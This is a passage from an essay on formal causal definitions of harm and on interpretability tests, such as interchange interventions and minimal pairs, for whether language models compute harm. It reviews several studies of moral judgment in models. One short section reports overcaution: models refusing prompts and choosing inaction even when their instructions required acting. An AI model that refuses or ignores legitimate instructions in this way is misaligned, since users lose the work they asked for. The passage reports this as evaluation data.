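One way to resist the argument is to deny that the verdicts should differ, as Beckers and colleagues do when they say that Richens and colleagues rely on moral intuitions about the shot. The other is to look for a structural difference between the theft and the shot that the model left out, and there may be one. Alice was already stalking Bob before she saw Eve, so she might have robbed him anyway, but she would never have shot him if Eve hadn't been there. The equation A = E therefore fits the shot better than the theft.

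But correcting that equation changes neither verdict, because both definitions set Alice's action by intervention, which replaces whatever equation it had. A new definition could take the equation into account, but we can also change the story so that Alice steals only when she sees a rival about to steal. The equations then match again, and the theft still seems harmful.

The further input must therefore come from elsewhere. The RBT definition uses the default action and the choice of paths, and the BCH definition uses the default utility and the choice between harm and strict harm. Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds by normality, an approach that *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) traces through several researchers' work. A world in which the assassin poisons the coffee is less normal than the actual one, so they disregard it, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

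This ranking also gives the modeller a lot of freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that someone could refute any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world the claim depends on. So if Beckers and colleagues added norms to handle their two-soldiers example, they would face the same charge of tailoring they bring against Richens and colleagues.

### What a network could read in the story

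A network that receives the stories as text also receives information that the equations leave out. It could use any of several facts to tell the merciful shot from the theft:

- **Purpose.** Alice fires to spare Bob pain, but steals for herself.
- **The kind of act.** Stealing might count as harmful whatever else it prevents.
- **The threat.** Bob is already Eve's prisoner in one story, while in the other he is still walking around the market.

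To include such a fact in a high-level model, a researcher has to choose one, list its possible values and write an equation that maps each value to a default or a set of paths. For example, the model might include every path if the agent meant to protect the victim, and otherwise leave out the path through the second attacker.

The original pair of stories can't show which fact a network uses, because all three differ between them. New stories could separate these facts. Alice might steal $1 so that Bob has at least something left, or shoot him out of hatred without knowing what Eve has planned. Neither change affects the equations for Bob's outcome. If a network labels the protective theft harmless and the hateful shot harmful, its labels follow Alice's purpose. If it labels every theft harmful and every shot harmless, its labels follow the kind of act, or perhaps just the word "steal".

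Labels that follow purpose might still reflect blame instead of harm, for example when Eve robs Robin. To test this, the researcher would need stories in which harm and blame differ, such as one in which Alice's gun goes off by accident and the shot happens to spare Bob from torture.

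## Writing a harm definition as a model that can be tested

Neither definition of harm can serve as a high-level model in its published form. The BCH definition is a test applied to a causal model, while a high-level model has to compute an answer step by step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines such a model as a deterministic causal graph that implements a function, with input nodes leading through inner nodes to output nodes. In the calendar example, the inputs are "six" and "August", the inner nodes hold 8 and 14, and the output is "February".

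In the example of the doctor whose patient has a rare allergic reaction, a causal model has variables for the drug, the allergy and the patient's health, but not for what her health would be without the drug. Both definitions need that value, which is defined by an intervention on the drug. A researcher can't swap it between two stories unless the high-level model has a variable for it.

The models below illustrate how to fill this gap. All the predictions and accuracy figures come from working through the equations by hand, not from an experiment on a network.

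### Twin networks

The usual way to turn a counterfactual outcome into an ordinary variable is a *twin network*, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013), a companion paper that went online much later, explains the idea with an example about two friends, Ann and Bob. Whether Ann goes to a party or stays away, Bob does the same 90% of the time. Tonight both are absent, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

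The answer depends on why Bob sometimes doesn't follow her. If it's because he is ill or busy, the answer is 90%. If it's because he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, since they are both absent and so he can't be angry tonight. The model therefore needs a background variable for Bob's state, and this variable must have the same value in the actual evening and the imagined one.

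Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, define the construction for any causal model:

1. Keep one copy of each background variable, meaning each variable that nothing else in the model determines.
2. Make a duplicate of every other variable.
3. Connect the duplicates to each other as the originals are connected, and connect both sets to the same background variables.

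To answer a counterfactual question, we enter our observations for the original variables. We cut the arrows into the duplicate of the action and set that duplicate to the alternative action. The duplicate of the outcome then holds the counterfactual result.

The patient's allergy is the background variable. In the original half of the model, she takes the drug and has a reaction. In the duplicate half, she has the same allergy but takes nothing, so she stays ill. Her health without the drug is now a variable with its own equation, and a researcher can look for a part of a network that stores its value.

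*Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) takes the same approach, combining twin networks with neural networks to estimate counterfactuals. A network with this structure could be a useful control. If a researcher knew where it computed the counterfactual outcome, an interchange intervention test should find it there.

### Three small models

All three models below receive a story with two parts: X, the action someone took, and K, the relevant facts, such as the country or the patient's allergy. They also share a function f(X, K), which gives the utility of the outcome that an action leads to. To keep the arithmetic short, utilities can only be 0, 0.5 or 1:

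- A waiter has 0 without a tip and 1 with the usual tip.
- A patient has 0 after an allergic reaction, 0.5 if she stays ill and 1 if she is cured.
- Robin has 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if he has no golf clubs but nobody robs him, and 1 if he has clubs and nobody robs him.

**Model A** follows the RBT definition. A rule r(K) gives the default action for each kind of story.

- U = f(X, K), the utility of the actual outcome
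- U* = f(r(K), K), the utility under the default action
- L = max(0, U* − U), the loss
- V = "harmful" if L is above 0, and otherwise "harmless"

U is in one half of a twin network and U* is in the other. The full RBT definition also averages over whatever the story leaves uncertain, but these stories state every relevant fact, so no averaging is needed.

**Model B** follows the BCH definition. A rule g(K) gives the default utility, because Beckers and colleagues treat this utility as context-dependent.

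- U = f(X, K), as before
- d = g(K), the default utility
- H₁ = 1 if U is below d, and otherwise 0
- M = the highest utility that any option would bring under any contingency
- H₂ = 1 if M is above U, and otherwise 0
- V = "harmful" if H₁ and H₂ are both 1, and otherwise "harmless"

H₁ and H₂ correspond to conditions H1 and H2 of the definition. The model leaves out H3, so it computes harm and not strict harm.

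**Model C** is a rival that involves no comparison at all.

- U = f(X, K), as before
- V = "harmful" if U is below 0.5, and otherwise "harmless"

A network might learn something like model C if most of the bad outcomes in its training data had the label "harmful".

### What model B hides in one variable

Model B looks about as simple as model A, but only because M stands for a large computation. The BCH definition says that harm requires *some* alternative and *some* contingency with a better outcome. A chain of variables can't express "some" directly, so the modeller has to write out every combination of an action and a set of variables held fixed, as *Counterfactual Harm* describes, and take the best outcome.

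Each combination needs its own copy of the causal model, so the twin network grows from two copies to many. Beckers and colleagues take a small example from Carlson and colleagues. Barney has a painful disease. On Monday he can take pill A, and on Tuesday he can take pill B. Both pills together would cure him completely (utility 1), pill A alone would cure him partially (0.5), and without pill A nothing helps (0). He is misinformed about the effects, so he takes pill B only if he has not taken pill A. In fact he takes pill A, skips pill B and is partially cured.

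To decide whether taking pill A harmed him, we consider two contingencies, because pill B is the only other variable. One holds nothing fixed, and the other holds pill B at "not taken".

| Pill A | Held fixed | Pill B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | Nothing | Not taken | 0.5 |
| Taken | Pill B | Not taken | 0.5 |
| Not taken | Nothing | Taken | 0 |
| Not taken | Pill B | Not taken | 0 |

The best of the four is M = 0.5, which is no better than what happened, so H₂ is 0. Taking pill A therefore did not harm Barney, even though he is below the default of full health. A complete cure also required pill B, which he did not take, and a contingency can only hold a variable at its actual value. Skipping pill B did harm him, because taking it with pill A would have cured him completely. The label therefore depends on the event in question as well as on the story.

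With n other variables there are 2ⁿ contingencies, and the model needs that many copies for each option. The driverless car example has three options and two other variables that matter, one for hitting the fence and one for hitting the vehicle, so its model needs 3 × 4 = 12 copies. With ten such variables, each option needs 1,024 copies, and with twenty, more than a million.

Some of these copies are redundant. Changing the action has no effect on a variable that doesn't depend on it, so holding that variable fixed makes no difference. The modeller only needs to count variables on a path from the action to the outcome. This reduces the number of copies when a long story is full of irrelevant detail, but not when it describes a long chain of consequences.

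### Is the growth a problem?

Han and colleagues show that duplicating a model once, to form a twin network, adds fairly little complexity. They measure how tangled a causal graph is by its *treewidth*, because the running time of the standard algorithms for reasoning with probabilities grows exponentially with it. The twin network of a model with treewidth w has a treewidth of at most 2w + 1. In their experiments on random networks with 50 to 300 variables, the structures they built for twin networks were always less than twice as wide as those for the original models, and often much less than twice as wide.

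The same paper covers networks with N copies, for which the limit is N(w + 1) − 1. For a model with w = 3, the limit is 7 for a twin network and 47 for twelve copies. An appendix extends the result to some networks with arrows between copies, which matters for model B because a held variable takes its value from the actual world. These algorithms are unnecessary if a story states every fact, because each copy can be solved one equation at a time. The total work is then roughly proportional to the number of copies, which still doubles with each additional variable.

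In an appendix to *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harms someone is *DP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one may take very long. A DP problem combines an NP question with a question for which a counterexample is quick to check. For harm, the first question is whether a better alternative and contingency exist, and the second is whether the cause contains any unnecessary parts. When the cause is a single action, as in all the stories here, only the first question remains, and model B answers it by writing out every copy.

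The proof shows that harm is at least as hard as causation by turning any question about causes into one about harm. It adds an outcome variable worth 0 if the effect occurs and 1 if it doesn't, and sets the default to 1. The event then harms the person exactly when it causes the effect. Finding the *amount* of harm takes little more computation. A computer that could answer NP questions instantly could find it by repeatedly halving a list of the n possible amounts, which would take only about log₂ n questions.

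Beckers and colleagues don't expect these results to matter much in practice. They argue that many cases of interest have few variables with few values, so checking everything is quick. Large policy decisions probably contain symmetries that make them easier than the worst case. The but-for test is also often enough, and it requires only one copy per option. Richens and colleagues reply that most machine learning problems have too many actions and outcomes to list.

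For testing a network on short stories, I think Beckers and colleagues are right, because a researcher can choose stories with two or three relevant variables. But even if a swap shows that part of a network stores M, the network may have computed M by checking contingencies or by a shortcut that usually gives the same value. To find out, the researcher would need a larger model with a separate variable for each copy, which is feasible for Barney's four copies but not for a million.

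### Five stories and three sets of labels

The next step is to calculate every variable for stories from the earlier sections, which requires rules for the defaults in models A and B. In model A, r(K) returns "leave the usual tip" in the United States, "leave nothing" in Europe, "follow the guidelines" for the doctor and "keep the clubs" for Batman. In model B, g(K) returns 1 for an American waiter, 0 for a European one, 1 for a patient (a cure) and 0.5 for Robin (no clubs and no robbery).

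| Story | U | U* | d | M | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American waiter, no tip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| American waiter, usual tip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| European waiter, no tip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Standard drug, allergic reaction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Batman withholds clubs, Eve robs Robin | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |

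Models A and B give the same labels to all three tips, because following the local custom would leave the waiter exactly at the default utility. They give different labels to the other two stories, because the doctor and Batman both took the default action and the result was still below the default utility.

The models label the doctor story differently only because the guidelines are the default. If the default were no treatment, which Richens and colleagues prefer here, U* would be 0.5 and model A would also label the story harmful.

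### Swapping a variable between stories

Chang and colleagues explain that a swap in a high-level model affects only the variables downstream of the one replaced. In model B, a new value of d can therefore change H₁ and V, but U and M keep their values from the base story.

The table uses two kinds of swap. An "outcome" swap replaces U, which all three models contain. A "standard" swap replaces the value U is compared with (U* in model A, d in model B). Model C has no such variable, so its prediction for a standard swap is its label for the base story.

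| Base | Source | Swapped | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American waiter, no tip | European waiter, no tip | Standard | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| European waiter, no tip | American waiter, no tip | Standard | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| American waiter, no tip | American waiter, usual tip | Outcome | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| American waiter, usual tip | American waiter, no tip | Outcome | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
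| European waiter, no tip | Allergic reaction | Standard | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| European waiter, no tip | Withheld clubs | Standard | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| American waiter, no tip | Allergic reaction | Standard | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| American waiter, no tip | Withheld clubs | Standard | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |

In the fifth row, the European waiter still has a utility of 0, and a tip would still have raised it to 1. Model B takes d = 1 from the patient's story, which puts the waiter below the default, so its prediction changes to "harmful". Model A takes U* = 0 from the same story, because the guidelines led to the reaction, and its prediction stays "harmless". In the last two rows, model A's prediction changes instead, from "harmful" to "harmless", while model B's stays the same.

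No ordinary story would combine a waiter with a patient's standard. This unusual combination is useful because it makes the two models give different outputs on a base story that they label the same way without it.

### How a network that computes the wrong model would score

Suppose a network computes model A exactly, and a researcher tests it against model B. Nothing in the network stores d, so the best candidate for d is probably the location that stores U*. Of the eight pairs in the table, the network's output after the swap matches model B's prediction only in the four tip pairs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 50%.

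That figure depends as much on the choice of pairs as on the network. The accuracy would be 100% with tip pairs only, and 90% with nine tip pairs for every pair like the last four. If the network's default for the doctor were no treatment, the two pairs with the allergic reaction would also match, and the accuracy would be 6/8, or 75%.

A less selective test would use every ordered pair of different stories. The five stories give 20 pairs, and with two kinds of swap there are 40 cases:

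| Network computes | Standard swaps matching B | Outcome swaps matching B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Model C | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Model B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

In the network that computes model A, other locations match less often on the standard swaps. The location that holds the finished verdict matches in 9 of 20 cases, as does a location that has no effect on the output.

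The network that computes model C does better than the one that computes model A, even though it makes no comparison. Model C gives the same label as model B in four of the five stories, so the two also agree on most of the swaps. The network fails only when the default in use is the European waiter's, because only in that story is a low utility not below the default. To rule out model C, a researcher therefore needs many more stories like this one, in which someone is badly off but no worse off than they could expect.

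Removing the prompts that a network answers incorrectly is a common precaution, but it would make matters worse here. Feucht and colleagues kept only prompts that Llama answered correctly, which makes sense when a calendar provides the answers. If a researcher used model B's labels as the answer key, this filter would remove the allergic reaction and the withheld clubs for the network that computes model A, leaving only the tips. For the network that computes model C, it would remove the European waiter. Both networks would then match model B in every remaining case and score 100%. The number of stories removed should appear next to the accuracy, because it could still reveal the problem.

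The five stories also do not test model B's causation check. In all 40 cases, H₂ is 1 whenever H₁ is 1, so a simpler model without the check would make the same predictions. The story of Barney's pills would distinguish the two models. If the default is 1, Barney ends up below it, but nothing better was available under any contingency, so model B labels pill A harmless and the simpler model labels it harmful.

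### The checklist applied to harm

Each model can now be checked against the six requirements drawn from the arithmetic experiments. "Published" marks what the definition supplies, and "chosen" marks what had to be added for this illustration.

| Requirement | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Published: actual outcome, default outcome, loss. Chosen: a verdict | Published: outcome, default utility, both checks. Chosen: M as one variable | Chosen |
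| Values | Chosen: 0, 0.5 and 1 | Published: utilities from 0 to 1. Chosen: only three of them | Chosen: 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Equations | Published: L. Chosen: f and r | Published: H₁, H₂ and V. Chosen: f and g | Chosen: f and the cut-off at 0.5 |
| Translation from text | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| Reading the output | Published: an amount of harm. Chosen: any amount above 0 counts as "harmful" | Published: a yes or no. Chosen: the words that express it | Chosen |
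| A prediction for every swap | Chosen: U* is a separate variable even when the default action was taken | Chosen: M includes the action taken | No further choice |

All three models are complete enough to test, but the published definitions supply mainly the last steps, which turn U and U*, or U, d and M, into a verdict. Getting those numbers from the words of a story requires f and a rule for the default. In the five stories, every difference between models A and B comes from the rules r and g, which neither group published.

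Translating the text takes more decisions than one row suggests. For the robbery, someone has to decide that the question is about Batman and not Eve, that "she will not dare rob him" means a golf club would certainly have prevented the robbery, and that Robin's utility is 0 if he is robbed while holding clubs. The equation for f has to return a value for that last case even though it never occurs in the story and arises only in a copy of the model that gives Robin the clubs while holding the robbery fixed.

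The choices in the last row were less obvious because they don't affect any label. In model A, U* equals U whenever someone takes the default action. A modeller could store them as two variables, as a twin network does, or add a shortcut that returns "harmless" whenever the action is the default. Both versions give every story the same label, but their predictions differ if we copy U = 0 from the patient with the allergic reaction into a base case where the standard drug cured the patient. The two-variable version predicts "harmful" because U* is still 1, while the shortcut version predicts "harmless" because the doctor still followed the guidelines. The RBT definition doesn't determine which prediction is right, because it doesn't cover cases where an action's actual outcome differs from what the same action would have led to in the same circumstances.

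Model B is similarly ambiguous about whether M includes the action actually taken. On an ordinary story this makes no difference, since that action can't have a better outcome than itself. It does matter in the fourth row of the table of swaps, where the base is an American waiter who received a tip and the source is one who didn't. If M includes the tip, something better than 0 was available and the prediction is "harmful". If M covers only the other options, the sole alternative is leaving no tip and the prediction is "harmless". The wording of the BCH definition allows x′ to be any value of X, which slightly favours including the tip. A researcher can either fix such choices before the test or use them as rival hypotheses about how the network works.

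With the newer method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, a researcher specifies in advance only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. The method takes the expected answers from the network itself. This works well when the base should take on the source's answer. A rule for swapping a default is harder to write, because the effect depends on how well off the person in the base story is and whether anything better was available. The rule would have to combine these facts, which amounts to writing model B's equations for H₁, H₂ and V again.

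The method might still help with g, the rule for the default, because it allows a researcher to measure a variable with a separate question. The researcher could ask the network whether a waiter in Chicago would expect a tip, instead of deciding what the waiter is owed. The network's answer would then set the default. This assumes that the network uses the same default when it judges harm as when it answers a question about tipping.

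## Moral judgment inside fourteen language models: what experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have used an interchange intervention to test a network against a formal definition of harm, though researchers have run such tests for other human concepts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), for example, tests a fully specified causal model of how a language model tracks what characters in a story believe. Work on harm has so far lacked either the formal definition or the intervention. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, copy activations from harmless prompts into runs on nearly identical harmful ones, but they use "harmful" to describe text that a language model should not produce, not an event that leaves someone worse off. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* defines harm formally but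 uses no interchange interventions.

The closest evidence comes from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, in which Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether language models have separate components for moral questions or use the same ones to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. They studied 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their swaps resemble interchange interventions, but they had no high-level model to predict the results. They wanted to know which kinds of prompt a component matters for, not which quantity it stores.

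### Pairs that differ in one thing

A language model might complete the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The prompt is about morality, requires a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these features.

Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens (words or parts of words). One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs, such as trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion, involve prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. Descriptive pairs contrast better and worse things or situations, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after a drought.

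Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the version intended as better, at least four identified the intended kind of standard, and the pair's median moral rating fell within set limits. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

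Each phrase appears in two main frames. Both begin with the same two sentences, in which a sunny day is good and a flat tire is bad. The phrase comes next, followed by "is morally" in one frame and "is" in the other. The score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "good" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones.

### Swapping the output of attention heads

An *attention head* is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Liga and colleagues measured the effect of each head as follows:

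1. Run the language model on the worse version of a pair and record the score.
2. Run it again, but replace one head's output with its output on the better version.
3. Record how far the score moves.
4. Repeat this for every head, then divide each head's effect by the total for that pair to get its *share*.

The last step corrects a misleading first result. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on an early set of controls, mainly because almost every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs. The controls differed from the moral pairs in subject, frame and answer words, and any of these differences might have caused the larger effects.

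The researchers used 73 older moral pairs to pick ten heads in each language model, then tested those heads on the new pairs. The heads affect moral answers but are not specific to them. With "morally" in the prompt, their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), though the ten heads' share was still four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads.

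To test whether the language models depend on these heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of short first-person scenarios labelled acceptable or unacceptable. This removed 37 to 39% of the difference in average score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, while replacing random heads removed 1 to 3%. The ranking of the scenarios changed much less. With one type of prompt, the chance that an acceptable scenario scored higher than an unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86.

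The results also depend on how the language model gives its answer. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" on moral pairs, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. A harm test that asks for a yes or no might therefore involve different components from one that asks for a word such as "bad".

Liga and colleagues also examined *features*, which are directions that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, learns in order to describe a network's activations. Most of the features that had seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts turned out to detect the word "morally". Descriptive phrases ending in that word activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did, and removing the word from moral phrases cut activation to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. A researcher who looked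 for harm by comparing prompts with and without the word "harmful" could similarly mistake features that detect the word for features that represent harm. However, the features captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so these results don't rule out moral information elsewhere in the network.

The language models do have such information, since they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of prompts when completing the words "is a matter of". In seven of the eight models tested, disrupting a direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%, and weakened other preferences less or not at all. This suggests that the models judge good or bad through a process shared across standards, with a small contribution from the kind of standard involved.

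### Bad luck without bad conduct

The result most relevant to harm comes from 58 additional pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. One pair contrasts winning a raffle at a village fair with losing it, and another contrasts getting through the winter without a cold with catching one. Without the word "morally", the ten heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs about non-moral norms (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.09), and 1.22 times the share they carried on descriptive pairs about things. With "morally", the share for the new pairs was about halfway between the shares for the other two kinds. Language models that were more lenient than the human annotators checked the labels for the new pairs.

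This fits a bad-outcome model such as model C, which labels an event harmful whenever the person ends up badly off, regardless of anyone's conduct. Without the word "morally", the heads carried as large a share on pairs where nobody's conduct was in question as on pairs about conduct. But with the word, they carried a somewhat larger share on pairs about conduct (ratio 1.11), which model C doesn't explain.

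But the result also fits a caused-loss model, such as A or B, which compares the outcome with a default. The BCH definition covers natural events too, and a winter with a cold is a loss compared with a healthy one. Cases like that of the untipped European waiter are needed to distinguish the two kinds of model, but Liga and colleagues were asking a different question, so they had no reason to include any.

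The swaps also can't distinguish the models. Suppose a network computes model A, and we copy a value from "comforting a crying child" into "mocking a crying child". Copying the outcome, the loss or the final verdict changes the answer from "harmful" to "harmless", so a head that stored any of them would move the answer in the same direction.

The ten heads may well carry something broader than harm. Even on descriptive pairs, such as those about the taste of strawberries, their share was four times that of random heads. Perhaps a network computes harm elsewhere and passes the result to these heads, along with judgments about other subjects. Liga and colleagues write that they "cannot currently tell what the head exactly computes".

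They also wrote 23 sets of "twins", which keep the danger the same but change who faces it. For example, a driver sets off with a child's seatbelt unfastened in one twin and the driver's own unfastened in the other. If the possible injuries are equally bad, each definition assigns both twins the same amount of harm. Yet the preference for the safer version was stronger when someone else was at risk in 11 of 28 combinations of language model and frame, and weaker in none. So the score can't measure only the amount of harm. It might also reflect blame, or the view that people are entitled to risk their own safety.

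### Is morality more than one dimension of harm?

Some psychologists argue that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm. In *moral foundations theory*, they are instead based on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five concerns in a different set of 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

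The researchers started with a published set of short scenarios, used a language model to expand it to roughly 200 scenarios per moral concern, and asked human experts to review the additions. For each concern, they averaged the network's activations at the last token of its scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting group, which gave a direction in the activations. They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

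All five directions separated moral content from a "social norms" baseline in each of the seven models without instruction tuning, although the separation was sometimes weak. Adding a direction to the activations changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The change was nearly proportional to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. The researchers conclude that the results support several moral dimensions over a single dimension of harm.

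The evidence does not establish this conclusion. The scenarios differ in topic as well as in moral concern, so a direction for "care" might partly represent talk of illness and insults. Yu and colleagues checked length and emotional tone, and found that the categories were similar in length and that the moral ones were not uniformly more negative than the social norms. But their scenarios were not minimal pairs, and they had only one category of non-moral norm, whereas Liga and colleagues had four. Someone who thinks all wrongs involve perceived harm would still expect a network to distinguish betrayal from disobedience. Yu and colleagues list how their directions relate to this harm-based theory as an open question.

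The two studies are compatible, because a network can represent what kind of wrong someone has committed and still use shared components to reach a verdict. Neither study tests for the comparison with a default that both the BCH and RBT definitions require.

### Dilemmas with inaction as the default

Behavioural tests can show which distinctions a high-level model would have to reproduce, but they can't locate a computation inside a network. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small to medium-sized language models on 90 dilemmas, including trolley cases, medical choices and rescues. Each dilemma gives the consequences of every action and of doing nothing. Inaction is the default, and a refusal to answer counts as inaction.

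The researchers first let each language model choose freely, then gave it an ordered list of priorities. Without a list, nine of the ten models behaved most like an agent that puts avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. With a list, most scored between 0.87 and 0.99 when a ban on direct harm came first, and between 0.72 and 0.93 when the instructions were to minimise harm.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the language models handle prohibitions better than comparisons of harm. But they warn that scores for different lists of rules aren't comparable, because the lists differ in the number and kinds of rules. Scores for separate rules within one list are better evidence. Almost all the language models satisfied the ban on direct harm, but they differed widely on minimising the number of people harmed.

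Language models can respond differently to two trolley cases with the same outcome, which matters for a harm model. In one case, pulling a lever saves five people and kills one. In the other, pushing a large person off a bridge does the same. All ten language models pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs, but nine of them chose inaction over pushing in more than half of runs, even when their instructions required the push.

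Neither definition explains the difference by the amount of harm, because each gives the same amounts in both cases. RBT harm, added up person by person with inaction as the default, is one death's worth for acting and none for inaction. BCH harm, with staying alive as everyone's default, is one death's worth for acting and five for inaction. An agent that minimises expected deaths plus λ times RBT harm acts in both cases if λ is below 4 and in neither if it is above 4. To reproduce the language models' choices, a high-level model would need another variable, perhaps for physical contact or for using a person as a means.

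Singh and colleagues suggest that the avoidance may also come from safety training that discourages text about hurting people. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused 19% of prompts, which makes its results harder to interpret. Trolley problems are also so common in training data that the models may have learned the usual answers.

### Can language models judge actual causes?

BCH harm also depends on Halpern's definition of an actual cause. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) combines that definition with findings on how people judge causes. It introduces a benchmark of 1,093 short stories, each with a question about whether one event caused another. In one story, Janet, whose job is to oil a machine, forgets to do it. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and doesn't oil it either. The machine breaks down, and the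 benchmark's answer is that Kate's omission was a cause too.

The method has three stages. First, the language model lists the events in the story. It then decides whether each event is an actual cause, a but-for cause, a sufficient cause, a norm violation or an intentional act. Finally, a fixed set of rules turns these answers into a yes or no.

| Stories | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the method | Human average |
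|---|---|---|---|
| Existing causal judgment test | 66.84% | 75.51% | 69.60% |
| New set of 1,093 stories | 63.77% | 71.82% | 65.75% |

The last figure comes from four people who answered 100 of the new stories. The human averages are low partly because people often disagree about such cases, and the answer key records only the majority view.

These gains are modest, since always answering "yes" would score 53.8% on the new set. The new set also suits the method, because Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing stories, then used the method's own rules to check that each rewritten story's annotations led to the right answer. The language models they tested are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

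The intermediate answers are more useful for thinking about harm. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each affected overall accuracy. GPT-4 seemed to rely heavily on whether an event was a but-for cause and to make little use of whether it was an actual cause. Few of the other language models made good use of actual causes either. A network that relied on but-for causes in this way would agree with the BCH definition in most stories, but not in cases of preemption, where an event is an actual cause without being a but-for cause.

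### Pairs that vary cause, default and outcome separately

To test a network for harm, a researcher would need pairs like those of Liga and colleagues that differ in only one ingredient of a definition. The table shows how to build them, mostly from the story of the man who looks after his neighbour's plant. The last column lists the high-level models whose verdict on the man or the doctor differs between the two versions.

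| What changes | One version | Other version | Verdict differs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | He promised to water the plant but forgot, and it died of thirst | He promised to water the plant but forgot, and rain kept it alive | A, B and C |
| Cause | He promised to water the plant but forgot, and it died of thirst | He promised to water the plant but forgot, and it died of blight | A and B |
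| Backup cause | He promised to water the plant but forgot, and it died of thirst just before blight would have killed it | He promised to water the plant but forgot, and it died of blight | B |
| Default action | He promised to water the plant but forgot, and it died of thirst | Nobody asked him to water the plant, and it died of thirst | A |
| Default utility | A doctor prescribes the standard drug, which usually cures people, and the patient stays ill | A doctor prescribes the standard drug, which seldom cures anyone, and the patient stays ill | B |

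These verdicts depend on several choices. In model A, the man's default is to water the plant only if he promised to, and the doctor's default is to prescribe the standard drug. In model B, the neighbour's default is a living plant whether or not anyone promised to water it, and the patient's default is whatever the drug usually achieves. The verdicts also depend on the assumptions that watering can't prevent blight and that a rarer drug would have cured the patient in both versions.

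Pairs that change only the outcome can't distinguish between the three high-level models, and most of the moral pairs in the study of fourteen language models probably change only the outcome. The backup-cause pair would show whether a network uses actual causes or but-for causes.

Human annotators should answer a separate question about each ingredient: how well off the neighbour ended up, whether watering would have helped, what he could reasonably expect, and what the man was supposed to do. A question about blame would also identify stories in which blame and harm always go together. The pairs also need frames with and without the word "harm", matched in token count so that their positions line up. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) recommends genuine paraphrases that keep the moral structure fixed, along with non-moral controls of the same length. Researchers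 should choose components on one set of pairs and test them on another, as Liga and colleagues did.

Once the ingredients vary separately, a researcher can also run more informative swaps between stories. Suppose that in the base story nobody asked the man to water the plant, and it died of thirst. In the source story, he promised to water it but forgot, and rain kept it alive. Model A labels both stories harmless. If we copy only the utility under the default action from source to base, model A compares the dead plant with a living one and predicts "harmful". If a head stored only the final verdict, copying its output would leave the answer at "harmless".

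## What a passed test would and would not show

Suppose a researcher writes out a complete harm model, finds a part of a network that seems to store the model's default, and gets the predicted answer in 95% of swaps. How well this score supports the claim that the network and the model compute harm in the same way depends on which alignment maps the researcher allowed, which pairs of stories were tested, and how many versions of the model the researcher tried first.

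### A theorem that makes almost any match possible

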